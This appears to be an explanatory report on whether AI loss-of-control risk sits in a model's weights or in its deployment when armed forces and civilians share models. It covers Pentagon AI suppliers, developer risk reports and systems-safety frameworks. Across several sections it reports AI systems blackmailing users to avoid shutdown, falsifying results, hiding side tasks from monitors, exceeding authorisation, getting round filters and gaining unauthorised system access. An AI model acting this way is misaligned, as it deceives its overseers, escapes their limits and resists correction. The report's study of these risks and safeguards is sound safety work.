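# Whether AI loss-of-control risk lies in the weights or in the deployment when armed forces and civilians share a model

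## How the same AI model comes to serve armed forces and civilians

Large language models are computer programs that write text, code and other output in reply to instructions in ordinary language. A few companies build the most capable ones. Since 2024 the United States military has used models from these companies, often from the same model families that write software for banks, answer questions for hospital staff and chat with the public. Some researchers worry about loss of control, in which such a model could act against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they could not easily stop it.

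When soldiers and civilians share an AI model, people disagree about where the risk of losing control of it lies. One view is that a bad tendency learned in training is part of the model and goes wherever the model is used, so it hardly matters whether the user is a bank clerk or an intelligence officer. The other view is that the risk depends on what an organisation connects the model to, what it lets the model do and who monitors it. Banks and armies differ on all three, so on this view a failure in one should not mean a failure in the other.

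### What training fixes and what an organisation adds

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. When someone types a question, software turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

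The weights begin as random numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text and scores its guess at each next token. The score, or loss, is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. It is close to zero for a confident right guess and large for a confident wrong one. An algorithm then nudges every weight w in the direction that would have made the loss smaller:

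w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

η is a small step size, and the derivative ∂L/∂w measures how much the loss changes when w changes a little. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

In post-training, the developer further adjusts the model's weights using examples of good answers, answers that human raters prefer, and problems with a checkable solution. The model learns much of its behaviour at this stage, such as refusing certain requests or asking before it deletes a file. If the developer chooses the rewards badly, the model also learns habits that nobody intended. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further for a narrower purpose, such as drafting a hospital's discharge letters, and produces a new set of weights.

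The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that gains in ability increasingly come from work after the initial training. The report includes in this work giving a model more computing power while it answers, which does not by itself change the weights. Two organisations can therefore run identical weights at different levels of ability.

Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. A developer can copy them to a commercial data centre and to a machine with no internet connection, and both copies will compute nearly the same probabilities from the same input.

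The input is seldom the same across deployments, though. The operator, the organisation that sets a model up for its users, usually writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions on the model's role, users and rules. The operator also decides which tools the model can use. A model only produces text, but the software around it can treat some of that text as a request to run a command, search a database or send an email, then carry out the request and feed the result back. A model that works through a long task in this way is an agent. Permissions set what it may do with its tools. For instance, it may be allowed to read a file but not change it.

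Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use "deployment context" to mean the intended use and environment, and "affordances" to mean what most people call tools. They also adopt a definition of an AI system that includes prompts and document stores as well as weights. By that definition, a bank and an army may share a model but run different systems.

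### What counts as losing control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide that, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which covers AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control" where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

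A coding agent once wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition of loss of control covers this incident, because for a moment nobody could reliably direct the agent. The Safety Report's definition excludes it because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues, who use this example, doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include anything so minor, since the Code lists loss of control among "systemic" risks, which must have a significant effect on the EU market. They also found the Safety Report's 2025 wording, "no clear path to regaining control", vague about cases where recovery is possible but extremely hard. The 2026 wording includes those cases.

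The documents also use different terms, with the Code referring to a model and the Safety Report to AI systems. This may only reflect which companies the Commission wrote the Code for. Still, readers who start from the Code will tend to look for the danger in what the developer ships, while those who start from the Safety Report will look at the whole installation.

Definitions of loss of control also differ on whose control matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) rightly notes that writers often leave "control" undefined. In the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, reproduced in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the test is whether the human operator can still prevent bad outcomes or return the system to a safe state. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the test is whether developers can still predict or steer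 the system. The two tests usually agree for a chatbot that its developer hosts. They could give different answers on a secret military network, because an operator might have a copy under control that the developer cannot see.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people can lose control passively, by ceding it, or because an AI system undermines their safeguards.

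Stix and colleagues replace the single threshold with degrees. The mildest, "deviation", causes some harm or inconvenience but is easily contained. Examples include the wiped database and an OpenAI agent that bought something when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Their examples include an AI system that escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing, and a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports until people take the systems offline. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, such as human extinction.

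The group drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. It found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works and judged 12 concrete enough to estimate their damage. It classed eight of these as bounded and four as strict. None was a deviation, and even the least harmful would cause about $30 billion of damage, so the group concluded that deviations fall short of loss of control proper.

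The degrees are useful, but the measurement behind them is weak. The group plots severity against persistence but uses the same dollar estimate for both, so the graph cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a slow one. They also concede that extinction may be over-represented because it is so easy to price.

Under this classification, every real incident up to 2025 was a deviation. A bank's misbehaving coding agent would almost certainly be one too. The open question is whether a deviation in one place is evidence about something worse in another, and the answer depends partly on which organisations run which models.

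### Who supplies the US military

As of December 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which all make well-known consumer chatbots, supply the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform and also have agreements covering its classified networks. Anthropic was the first to reach the classified networks but is no longer a supplier.

NIPRNet carries the US military's unclassified but often sensitive traffic and connects to the public internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet carries information classified up to secret, and the Pentagon keeps it separate from the public internet. JWICS carries top secret intelligence, also on separate infrastructure. For cloud services, the Pentagon uses a scale of Impact Levels. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), IL5 is the highest level for sensitive unclassified data, IL6 is for classified data, and IL7 covers top secret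 and other highly sensitive material.

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, built for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three have cleared IL5. ChatGPT's approval took months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). In September, the department's top AI official claimed that the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

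How much those users can do with it is less clear. In May *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's other name for the Defense Department), credited them with "hundreds of thousands of agents". In September an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) complained that GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other software to the models, and said "I can't build agents". The two may mean different things by "agents". The official paid for Claude at home and used it to finish four hours of office work in 20 minutes.

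Classified work runs under separate agreements. On 1 May 2026 the department announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for IL6 and IL7. The SpaceX deal brings in Grok because SpaceX now includes xAI, as Senator Warren's office pointed out in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The deals did not mean the models were already running, and DefenseScoop could not establish in May whether all eight companies already had authorisation. By September, though, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, was telling reporters how users of Maven compared ChatGPT with Grok. Maven is the military's main platform for organising intelligence, and Palantir operates it. Vincent's article describes the Pentagon's models as "military-tuned", which could mean anything from new weights to a new system prompt.

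Anthropic says Claude had been on classified government networks since June 2024, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. After a dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon set out in February 2026 to remove Claude within six months. The removal took longer. Michael said it was about 90% complete in September, and in October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the work said Claude had still been in use a week earlier, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran, according to the BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

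It is unclear how complete the break is. If Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) is accurate, Michael was asked on CNBC in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, and he excluded war and supply-chain activities but did not give a flat no. Meanwhile, Anthropic is expanding its work with civilian government. Business Today reported in *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* that the company announced a discount deal for federal, state and local agencies on 27 October and counts about 500 government organisations among its users.

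Elsewhere, the public record mostly concerns cyber defence. NATO's communications agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, and NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). Ukraine's digital ministry uses the same OpenAI programme to protect civilian infrastructure, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland have access. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also lists Japan and South Korea as OpenAI cyber partners. Military and civilian cyber defence overlapped before these models were adopted, because an alliance and a civilian ministry defend much the same kinds of software.

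### One model in two places

Suppose a developer sells one model to a bank and a military intelligence unit. The bank sets it up as a coding agent for its payments team. The agent can read and change the bank's source code, run tests and download software from the internet, and it often works overnight with nobody watching. The intelligence unit installs the same weights on a classified network as an analysis assistant that can only search a store of reports and write answers. An analyst reads each answer and decides what to do.

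The bank is imaginary, but the military use has precedents in the reported uses of Claude within Maven. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* includes a hypothetical from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom that shows what the assistant might do. Someone asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, and the system combines maintenance, supply, equipment and deployment records into an assessment that no single document contains.

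Suppose the model tends to report a job as finished when part of it has failed. At the bank, the agent skips a failing test and reports that the payments code is fixed. On the classified network, the supply records fail to load, and the assistant ranks the units anyway without mentioning the failure. Asking where this risk lies involves at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

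One question is whether the cause lies in the weights or in the deployment. Post-training may have rewarded work that looked complete, in which case the flaw is in the weights and both customers have it. Or the bank's system prompt may instruct the agent never to leave a task open, in which case the problem is specific to the bank's deployment. The weights might also hold a mild tendency that only such an instruction brings out. Running the same weights under a different prompt would help to tell these cases apart.

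When a bank and a military unit use the same model, the bank is more likely to notice a fault. It has automated tests, logs and customer complaints, so it would probably notice within weeks. The military unit has an analyst reading a plausible paragraph with no document to check it against. The bank's discovery could therefore be the unit's best warning if the fault is in the shared weights, but the unit would learn almost nothing from it if the cause is the bank's prompt.

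An intervention can work somewhere other than where the cause lies. If a model's weights lead it to leave failures unreported, its users can address the problem without changing the weights. A bank can refuse any code change that has not passed every test, and a military unit can have ordinary software display, above the assistant's answer, a list of every file that failed to load. If the bank's prompt caused the problem instead, the developer could still train the next version to report failures whatever the prompt demands, but would then have to get that version onto the unit's classified network.

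## The case that the risk is in the weights

If the bank's agent hides a failed test because of something in its weights, the intelligence unit has the same fault. Some people extend this reasoning into a general argument that the line between military and civilian use has little to do with where the danger comes from. It goes like this:

1. What a model does comes from its weights.
2. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so every copy behaves the same way.
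3. A model gets its dispositions in training, before anyone knows which customers will use it. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when certain conditions occur, even if they never have.
4. A capable enough model treats a boundary, such as a permission setting or a network filter, as an obstacle and gets past it.

So whether the customer is an army or a bank changes how much harm a failure does, but not what causes it.

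The argument is mainly about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or acts in ways its developer and users did not intend. If premises 1 to 3 are true, misalignment is a shared fault ("How disposition and deployment combine into risk" covers the arithmetic), but an army might still be able to contain it on its own network. Only premise 4 rules that out, so a person can accept the other three and still think network isolation matters a great deal.

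### Who argues this way

One informal version of the argument, from online discussion, uses Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films that controls the American nuclear arsenal and starts a world war. If Skynet had run on a commercial cloud service instead, a machine able to plan that war could presumably also have broken into military computers, and the war would have come slightly later for the same reason.

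One objection is that a system with no weapons would first have to break in to get them, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice. This objection fails in the thought experiment only because premise 4 assumes that nobody can stop the machine.

Alignment researchers have published more careful versions of this argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) warns that if powerful organisations such as AI developers or governments rely heavily on a model, it could use its access to manipulate their decisions or plant security flaws in their software. Anthropic calls this sabotage and gives three possible causes. The model might pursue a dangerous goal persistently, pursue one only in some situations, or make an innocent mistake when the stakes are high. A model in a ministry or a software company could go wrong in any of these ways.

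Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, whose group includes staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, ran leading models as agents in high-stakes simulations. In some simulations, the models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. In an earlier round, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. No real customer had set these models up, which supports premise 3. But the researchers wrote the scenarios, so the results cannot show how much of the behaviour came from training and how much from the scenarios.

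In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi makes a more pessimistic version of this argument. A more capable model is better at working out what examiners want to see, so it can score higher on alignment tests without being better aligned. Nobody yet knows how to read a model's preferences from its internal workings. If this is right, a good test result in one setting gives little assurance about how the model will behave in another.

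None of these researchers' arguments depends on the strongest form of premise 4, that no boundary can hold. Anthropic, for example, cites monitoring and security among its reasons for considering its models safe, which would make no sense if that form were true.

### How developers act on it

Developers generally assess a model and apply the result wherever that model is used. Anthropic (2026) published a single system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it described as two configurations of one model. In the card's summary, Anthropic described the alignment risk as "very low".

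These ratings are coarse. The same summary said "low" until June, when Anthropic corrected it to match the body of the card. In August the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how much more risk the change represents, but it suggests that Anthropic treats misbehaviour in one setting as evidence about others.

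OpenAI went further, announcing on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

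Headlines differed on whether OpenAI had shelved the release (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*) or cancelled it (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). Either way, OpenAI is keeping the underlying model. According to Asianet Newsable, it plans to train the base further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, for later GPT-6 versions.

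A developer that thought the problem was in the weights would do exactly this. But the episode is weaker evidence for the weights view than it first appears. A model can exceed its authority only where someone has set limits, so this failure partly depends on the deployment. Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which implies that the company might accept the same weights under other conditions. And OpenAI had recently added monitoring software designed to flag unusual agent behaviour within 15 minutes, which doesn't change the weights.

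### How Anthropic argues that a model will not commit sabotage

Anthropic's risk reports give the fullest account of what it takes to call a model safe. The first, Anthropic (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and relied heavily on the model's limitations. Opus 4 often failed at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and it could not reliably hide what it had done. Anthropic found these weaknesses more reassuring about long, secret schemes than about one-off actions.

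The February 2026 report is mostly about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. It distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model would pursue misaligned goals across a wide range of ordinary interactions and try to hide them, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in a narrow set of situations. Outside those situations, the model neither pursues the goal nor hides it. Anthropic tries to rule out the coherent kind first.

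The argument begins with what Anthropic expected before testing, based on three pieces of evidence. Opus 4.5, which had similar training, had been widely used without showing signs of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score each reinforcement learning environment from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage power-seeking. No score exceeded 18, although the grader failed to run on a small minority of environments. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, they found it hard to produce a coherent one, and one such model misbehaved in some settings but not in others.

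Anthropic then assessed Opus 4.6 through simulated scenarios, outside testing, monitoring of early use and a study of the model's internal workings. It found no dangerous coherent goals, but the model occasionally sent emails without permission and sometimes falsified results when a tool failed. Falsifying results closely resembles what the hypothetical assistant does when it ranks military units without mentioning that the supply records failed to load.

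Opus 4.6 was sometimes too eager to act without asking. In coding work, Anthropic could partly reduce this by changing the instructions, but that did not help when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Whether instructions could reduce the tendency therefore depended on the setting, even though the weights were the same.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reached a similar judgement about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company believed that the model had no dangerous coherent goals but found that the model would take misaligned actions in order to finish difficult tasks.

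A clean assessment means little if the model can hide its goals, so Anthropic also tested its ability to deceive. In a test called SHADE-Arena, researchers tell a model to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in text that a monitor read, and 16% without that reasoning step. Anthropic concluded that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly get caught, though it acknowledged that the test is not strong evidence.

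Bayes' theorem shows how these steps fit together. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model has a dangerous goal, and let s be the assessment's sensitivity, which is the chance that it would detect such a goal. If a safe model always passes, then after a clean result:

P(dangerous goal | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Anthropic does not give numbers, but suppose the probability that a model is dangerous is 5% before the assessment. If the assessment would catch nine dangerous models in ten, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.5%. If it would catch only half, the probability falls only to about 2.6%, five times as high. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a separate, nearly identical version of Anthropic's argument and disagreed mainly about the assessment's sensitivity.

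Sensitivity also depends on the kind of misalignment. Laboratory tests have many chances to catch a goal that the model pursues everywhere, but they could easily miss one that depends on conditions found only on a classified network. Anthropic says its case against context-dependent misalignment is weaker, and it assumes that rare, undiscovered forms may exist.

Finally, inside Anthropic, automatic monitors check at least 10% of most users' prompts to its coding agent, and a person must review code before it enters shared codebases. For outside customers, the company has no monitoring aimed at sabotage, only ordinary channels for voluntary reports of problems.

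That gap matters most for governments. Anthropic examines eight routes by which sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. One is "decision sabotage" in a major government, where a model would influence policy by shaping the information that reaches officials. Anthropic rates monitoring as a weak protection against this, the limited tools and access that governments are likely to give a model as a moderate one, and the model's lack of any tendency to do it as the strong one.

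The reasoning is that a model could not shift government policy with one odd answer. It would have to slant what it showed many officials over many interactions, which would take a persistent goal that testing would probably have caught. Anthropic's evidence that the model's tendencies do not change in government work is "a few very lightweight assessments". For the government case, the company therefore relies on premise 2, which it has tested only lightly. It also admits that its limited view of government use makes it harder to test for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an adversary plants in training to appear only under chosen conditions.

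Anthropic also expected governments to adopt AI slowly, since they are usually cautious about new technology. That expectation looks weaker given the number of users the Pentagon claims for GenAI.mil, even if many of them are only drafting memos. The company lists developments that would call its argument into question. One is credible evidence that a government using Claude relies on any language model in a way that lets the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Another is a new model in a setting where sabotage is a clear risk and fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of the model's behaviour. Claude's reported role in Maven makes it reasonable to ask whether the first has happened, and a classified network could plausibly meet the second.

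Anthropic is assessing its own product. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot in the August edition that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He made this conditional on Anthropic not leaving out the worst.

### Where the argument is weakest

Premise 1 is sound once it includes the input, which depends on the deployment.

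Premise 2 is one of the two weak ones. Copies of a model have the same weights, but they may still behave differently. If a model exaggerates threats only when its instructions mention an enemy, the bank's copy and the intelligence unit's copy both have this disposition, but the bank might use its copy for years without seeing it. The premise holds for coherent goals but fails for context-dependent ones, and most of what Anthropic has found looks more like the second kind. The sections "Whether a model behaves the same way in every setting" and "How military framing changes a model's stated values and choices" cover experiments on this.

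The military may not have an exact copy of the civilian model. Claude Gov, for example, is a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic lightly fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests in classified work. Anthropic says that even small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect alignment. It normally calls for a new assessment unless the extra training used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and there is good reason to expect no substantial change. "Whether a model tuned for the military is still the same model" discusses such versions.

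Such versions are also the main exception to premise 3, because the developer does know the customer when it trains them. The premise mostly holds otherwise, but it is less useful than it sounds because a disposition can exist long before anyone finds it. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Those behaviours may well have come from the weights, even though they were found only in deployment. The institute concludes that control should depend less on testing before release and more on gradual deployment and live monitoring.

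Premise 4 is the other weak one, at least for current models. They do sometimes act against boundaries, and Asianet Newsable reports that an OpenAI agent got round internet filters to use a public chatbot. But that is evidence about one filter, which may not have been a good one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They had reached the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. In a fourth incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. In all four, Anthropic's models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards. The incidents show what a model may do once it is through a gap, but not that it could have got through a well-built barrier. "What permissions,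 tool limits and network isolation prevent" looks at cases that test this more directly.

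## The case that the risk is in the deployment

Claude models got into real computer systems in those four incidents because people had connected them to the internet, three times by mistake and once on purpose. Without a connection, the same weights could not have reached any outside systems, whatever behavior training had produced.

A model can only do harm through something else, such as a tool or a person who acts on what it writes. Organisations choose these after training, so they can limit the harm without knowing what the model is like inside. Developers use this argument too. OpenAI has defended its Pentagon agreement partly by pointing to how it deploys its models. "Usage-policy exceptions for government and military customers" examines that claim.

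The modest version of this argument is that the deployment determines how much damage a flaw can do, which few people who place the risk in the weights would deny. The ambitious version is that banks and armies deploy models so differently that their failures stay distinct, and a failure at one is weak evidence about the other. Most of the published work supports only the modest version.

### Why Apollo Research sets the model aside

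A government might try to prevent loss of control by listing the abilities and tendencies that would make it possible, then testing models for them. Stix and colleagues think this would be ideal but doubt that anyone can do it yet. They distinguish capabilities (what a system can do under ideal conditions) from propensities (what it tends to do in real use, and so close to dispositions).

Researchers have not agreed on which abilities matter. The European Code and the 2025 edition of the Safety Report both mention deception and self-replication, but only the Safety Report mentions persuasion and offensive hacking. Researchers also disagree about what a given ability involves, such as whether a system acting on its own online would have to copy itself before people lost control of it.

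Setting thresholds is even harder. In 2025 Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was an ability, to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's was an effect, that a model had already sped up AI progress substantially. Neither company presented its threshold as the point at which people would lose control. There is also no agreed way to judge two middling abilities that are dangerous together.

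The group therefore concentrates on decisions that people make outside the model. These decisions also work whatever the cause of a failure. The group separates misalignment from "pure malfunction", which it illustrates with OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what a certain very rare string of characters referred to, the models explained the word "distribute". If an assistant cannot send email, neither a hidden goal nor a glitch like this can make it email a harmful message.

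All of this concerns what officials can act on now, so it is weak evidence about where the danger comes from. Restricting deployment could contain a danger that comes from the weights, just as isolating a patient can contain an infection before anyone has identified it. Stix and colleagues also call a better understanding of capabilities and propensities fundamental.

### Context, tools and permissions

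The first of the framework's three parts is the deployment context, which combines the environment and the use. Stix and colleagues compare a military system that only scans and transliterates archive documents with one actively used for targeting. Both are in a military environment, but they consider only the targeting system's context high-stakes.

A high-stakes context makes the results of a malfunction worse, without necessarily making a malfunction more likely. This is because people can reasonably expect severe harm, and because the surroundings are complex and leave little time to respond, so one failure can set off others before anyone steps in. The group's examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research. It would have an organisation decide whether its context is high-stakes, then trace how a failure could spread to connected systems. For a few uses, such as direct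 control of nuclear weapons, the group would rule out AI whatever the benefits or safeguards.

The archive example is a problem for the ambitious version of the argument. An army's archive scanner has more in common with a library's than with a targeting system, while software that runs a power grid is both civilian and high-stakes. The framework separates deployments by use, which often puts deployments within the same army in different categories.

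Next come affordances, or tools, such as internet access, email and the ability to prompt other AI systems. A system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials could give itself more computing power or wider privileges. For each affordance, the group would ask:

- Does the task need it?
- What actions would it make possible, and what harm could follow from each?
- Could a more advanced system talk a poorly informed user into granting more?

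The group recommends that permissions, which limit how a system may use its tools, follow the principle of least privilege. Under this established rule in computer security, a system gets only the permissions its task requires. The group also recommends that organisations weigh the benefit of each permission against the oversight they lose by granting it. A system allowed to run any code, for instance, can do so without its overseer knowing.

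The group works through the example of an assistant that manages someone's email. The proposed design gives the assistant access to the internet and the user's files and calendar, and permission to read, send and delete messages. The group removes internet access because the job does not need it, and replaces deletion with archiving, which the user can undo. It then narrows the remaining permissions. The assistant might attach files only from a folder that the user fills, or wait for approval before sending anything. The assistant could see when the user is busy but not why. The example leaves out attacks, such as an incoming email with hidden instructions for the assistant.

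These questions reveal much more to change at the bank than at the intelligence unit. The bank could restrict its agent to approved software and hold the agent's overnight changes until morning. The intelligence unit's assistant can already only search and write, so there is little left to restrict. The remaining risk is that an analyst may act on a wrong answer. A list of tools does not capture that risk very well, because the assistant affects the world mainly through people who believe its answers.

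The framework also still depends on the model, despite the decision to set it aside. The checklist includes questions about what an affordance would unlock given the system's capabilities and whether the system could manipulate its users, which nobody can answer without knowing something about the model. Stix and colleagues would also repeat the whole exercise if the user switched to a more capable model, which would make little sense if only the deployment mattered.

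In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues similarly describe the deployment environment by its criticality, meaning how much depends on it, and by the system's access and permissions. The two reports are not fully independent, since Charlotte Stix, the Apollo report's lead author, also belongs to the Safety Report's writing group.

The Safety Report lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an enabling environment. If all three are necessary, removing any one prevents it, which is probably the best argument for working on the deployment. A system administrator can disconnect a model from the internet, but nobody can reliably remove its propensity. The argument doesn't support the ambitious version, though, because every other copy of the model still has the propensity.

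### Safety as a property of the whole system

Long before language models, engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing learned that an accident can happen even when no single part has failed. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, applied this idea to AI, arguing that safety is not a property of a model.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain the engineering version of this case in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They use the engineer Nancy Leveson's method of describing any organisation or machine as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person or program) acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The system is safe while it stays within certain limits, and control is lost when it leaves them. Barrett and colleagues write that an AI might be "operating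 exactly as it was trained and still lead to hazards".

The intelligence unit could have an accident of this kind. Suppose that supply reports reach the classified network two days late because someone has to carry them over from another network. The search tool returns the newest reports it has, and the assistant summarises them accurately. The analyst has ten minutes, assumes the reports are current and recommends sending fuel to the wrong unit. No component broke, and testing the model would not have revealed the problem because the model worked correctly. The bank could not have this accident because it has no such delay.

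To find such cases in advance, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then map who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Finally, they look for actions that would be unsafe and work out how each could come about. Barrett and colleagues try this method on a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They deliberately leave out alignment, and their version covers only a simple control loop, without several agents working together. They say it is an open question whether the method would work for far more capable AI.

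The most combative case comes from Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), who work at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry. They argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that no test can show a model to be safe in general. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no standard test for all vehicles. By the same reasoning, a model's score on puzzles is little evidence of whether an army should use it to find targets.

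Engineers also state how reliable a safeguard must be. In the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a level 1 safeguard fails on 1% to 10% of the occasions when someone needs it, a level 3 safeguard on 0.01% to 0.1%, and a level 4 safeguard on 0.001% to 0.01%. Suppose the intelligence unit's assistant silently leaves out a report in one answer in 50, and the unit will accept one unnoticed omission in 100,000 answers. The separate software that lists missing files can then fail on at most this share of omissions:

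(1/100,000) ÷ (1/50) = 1/2,000 = 0.05%

That requires a level 3 safeguard. The model leaves things out as often as before, but its omissions now get past the analyst only 1/2,000 as often.

This only works if the safeguard fails independently of the model. If the unit used a second copy of the same model as the checker, both might miss the same omission. A misaligned model, unlike a faulty pump, might also look for a way past its safeguard. Writing in April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West regard such worries as speculative, but the break-ins that Anthropic has since reported make it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model will exceed its limits to finish a task.

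They also argue that armed forces do not keep their models properly separate from commercial ones, so someone who tampers with the data or parameters of a commercial model could compromise a military system as well. This helps the other side's case, because the risk is in the shared weights even if an attacker put it there.

Organisations can also have gaps in their controls. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied three systems-safety methods to an imaginary AI developer whose own staff use coding agents. The developer was based on companies' published safety frameworks and similar documents, which gave someone the authority to widen a deployment temporarily but gave nobody the matching authority to narrow one. The documents also named nobody responsible for pausing or restricting a model. Monitoring could take 30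 minutes to raise an alarm, while an agent acts in seconds.

Someone inside a real company may well have these jobs without the public knowing. Carlucci and colleagues also list a hazard in which safeguards do not match the abilities of the model in use. That is a failure of the system, but noticing it requires testing the model.

### Why military settings may fail in their own way

The ambitious version of the argument holds only if armed forces differ from civilian organisations in ways that affect how AI fails. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, gives the fullest account of such differences. He teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point and was writing in a personal capacity. He starts from a later argument by Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, because of caution, regulation and the difficulty of changing how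 people work. They make an exception for military AI.

One difference is the pressure to move quickly. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, as Sullivan quotes it, treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It also calls for a review of funding for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. A commander who doubts that a system is ready therefore has a reason to use it anyway. Combat may also leave little time to check an answer, one of the features that Stix and colleagues associate with failures that spread.

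Military deployments also face adversaries. Sullivan mainly uses them to explain the hurry, since armed forces plan for the worst that an enemy might do with AI. But an enemy can also look for inputs that make a model fail. Banks face criminals who do this too, so the difference is probably in resources and stakes.

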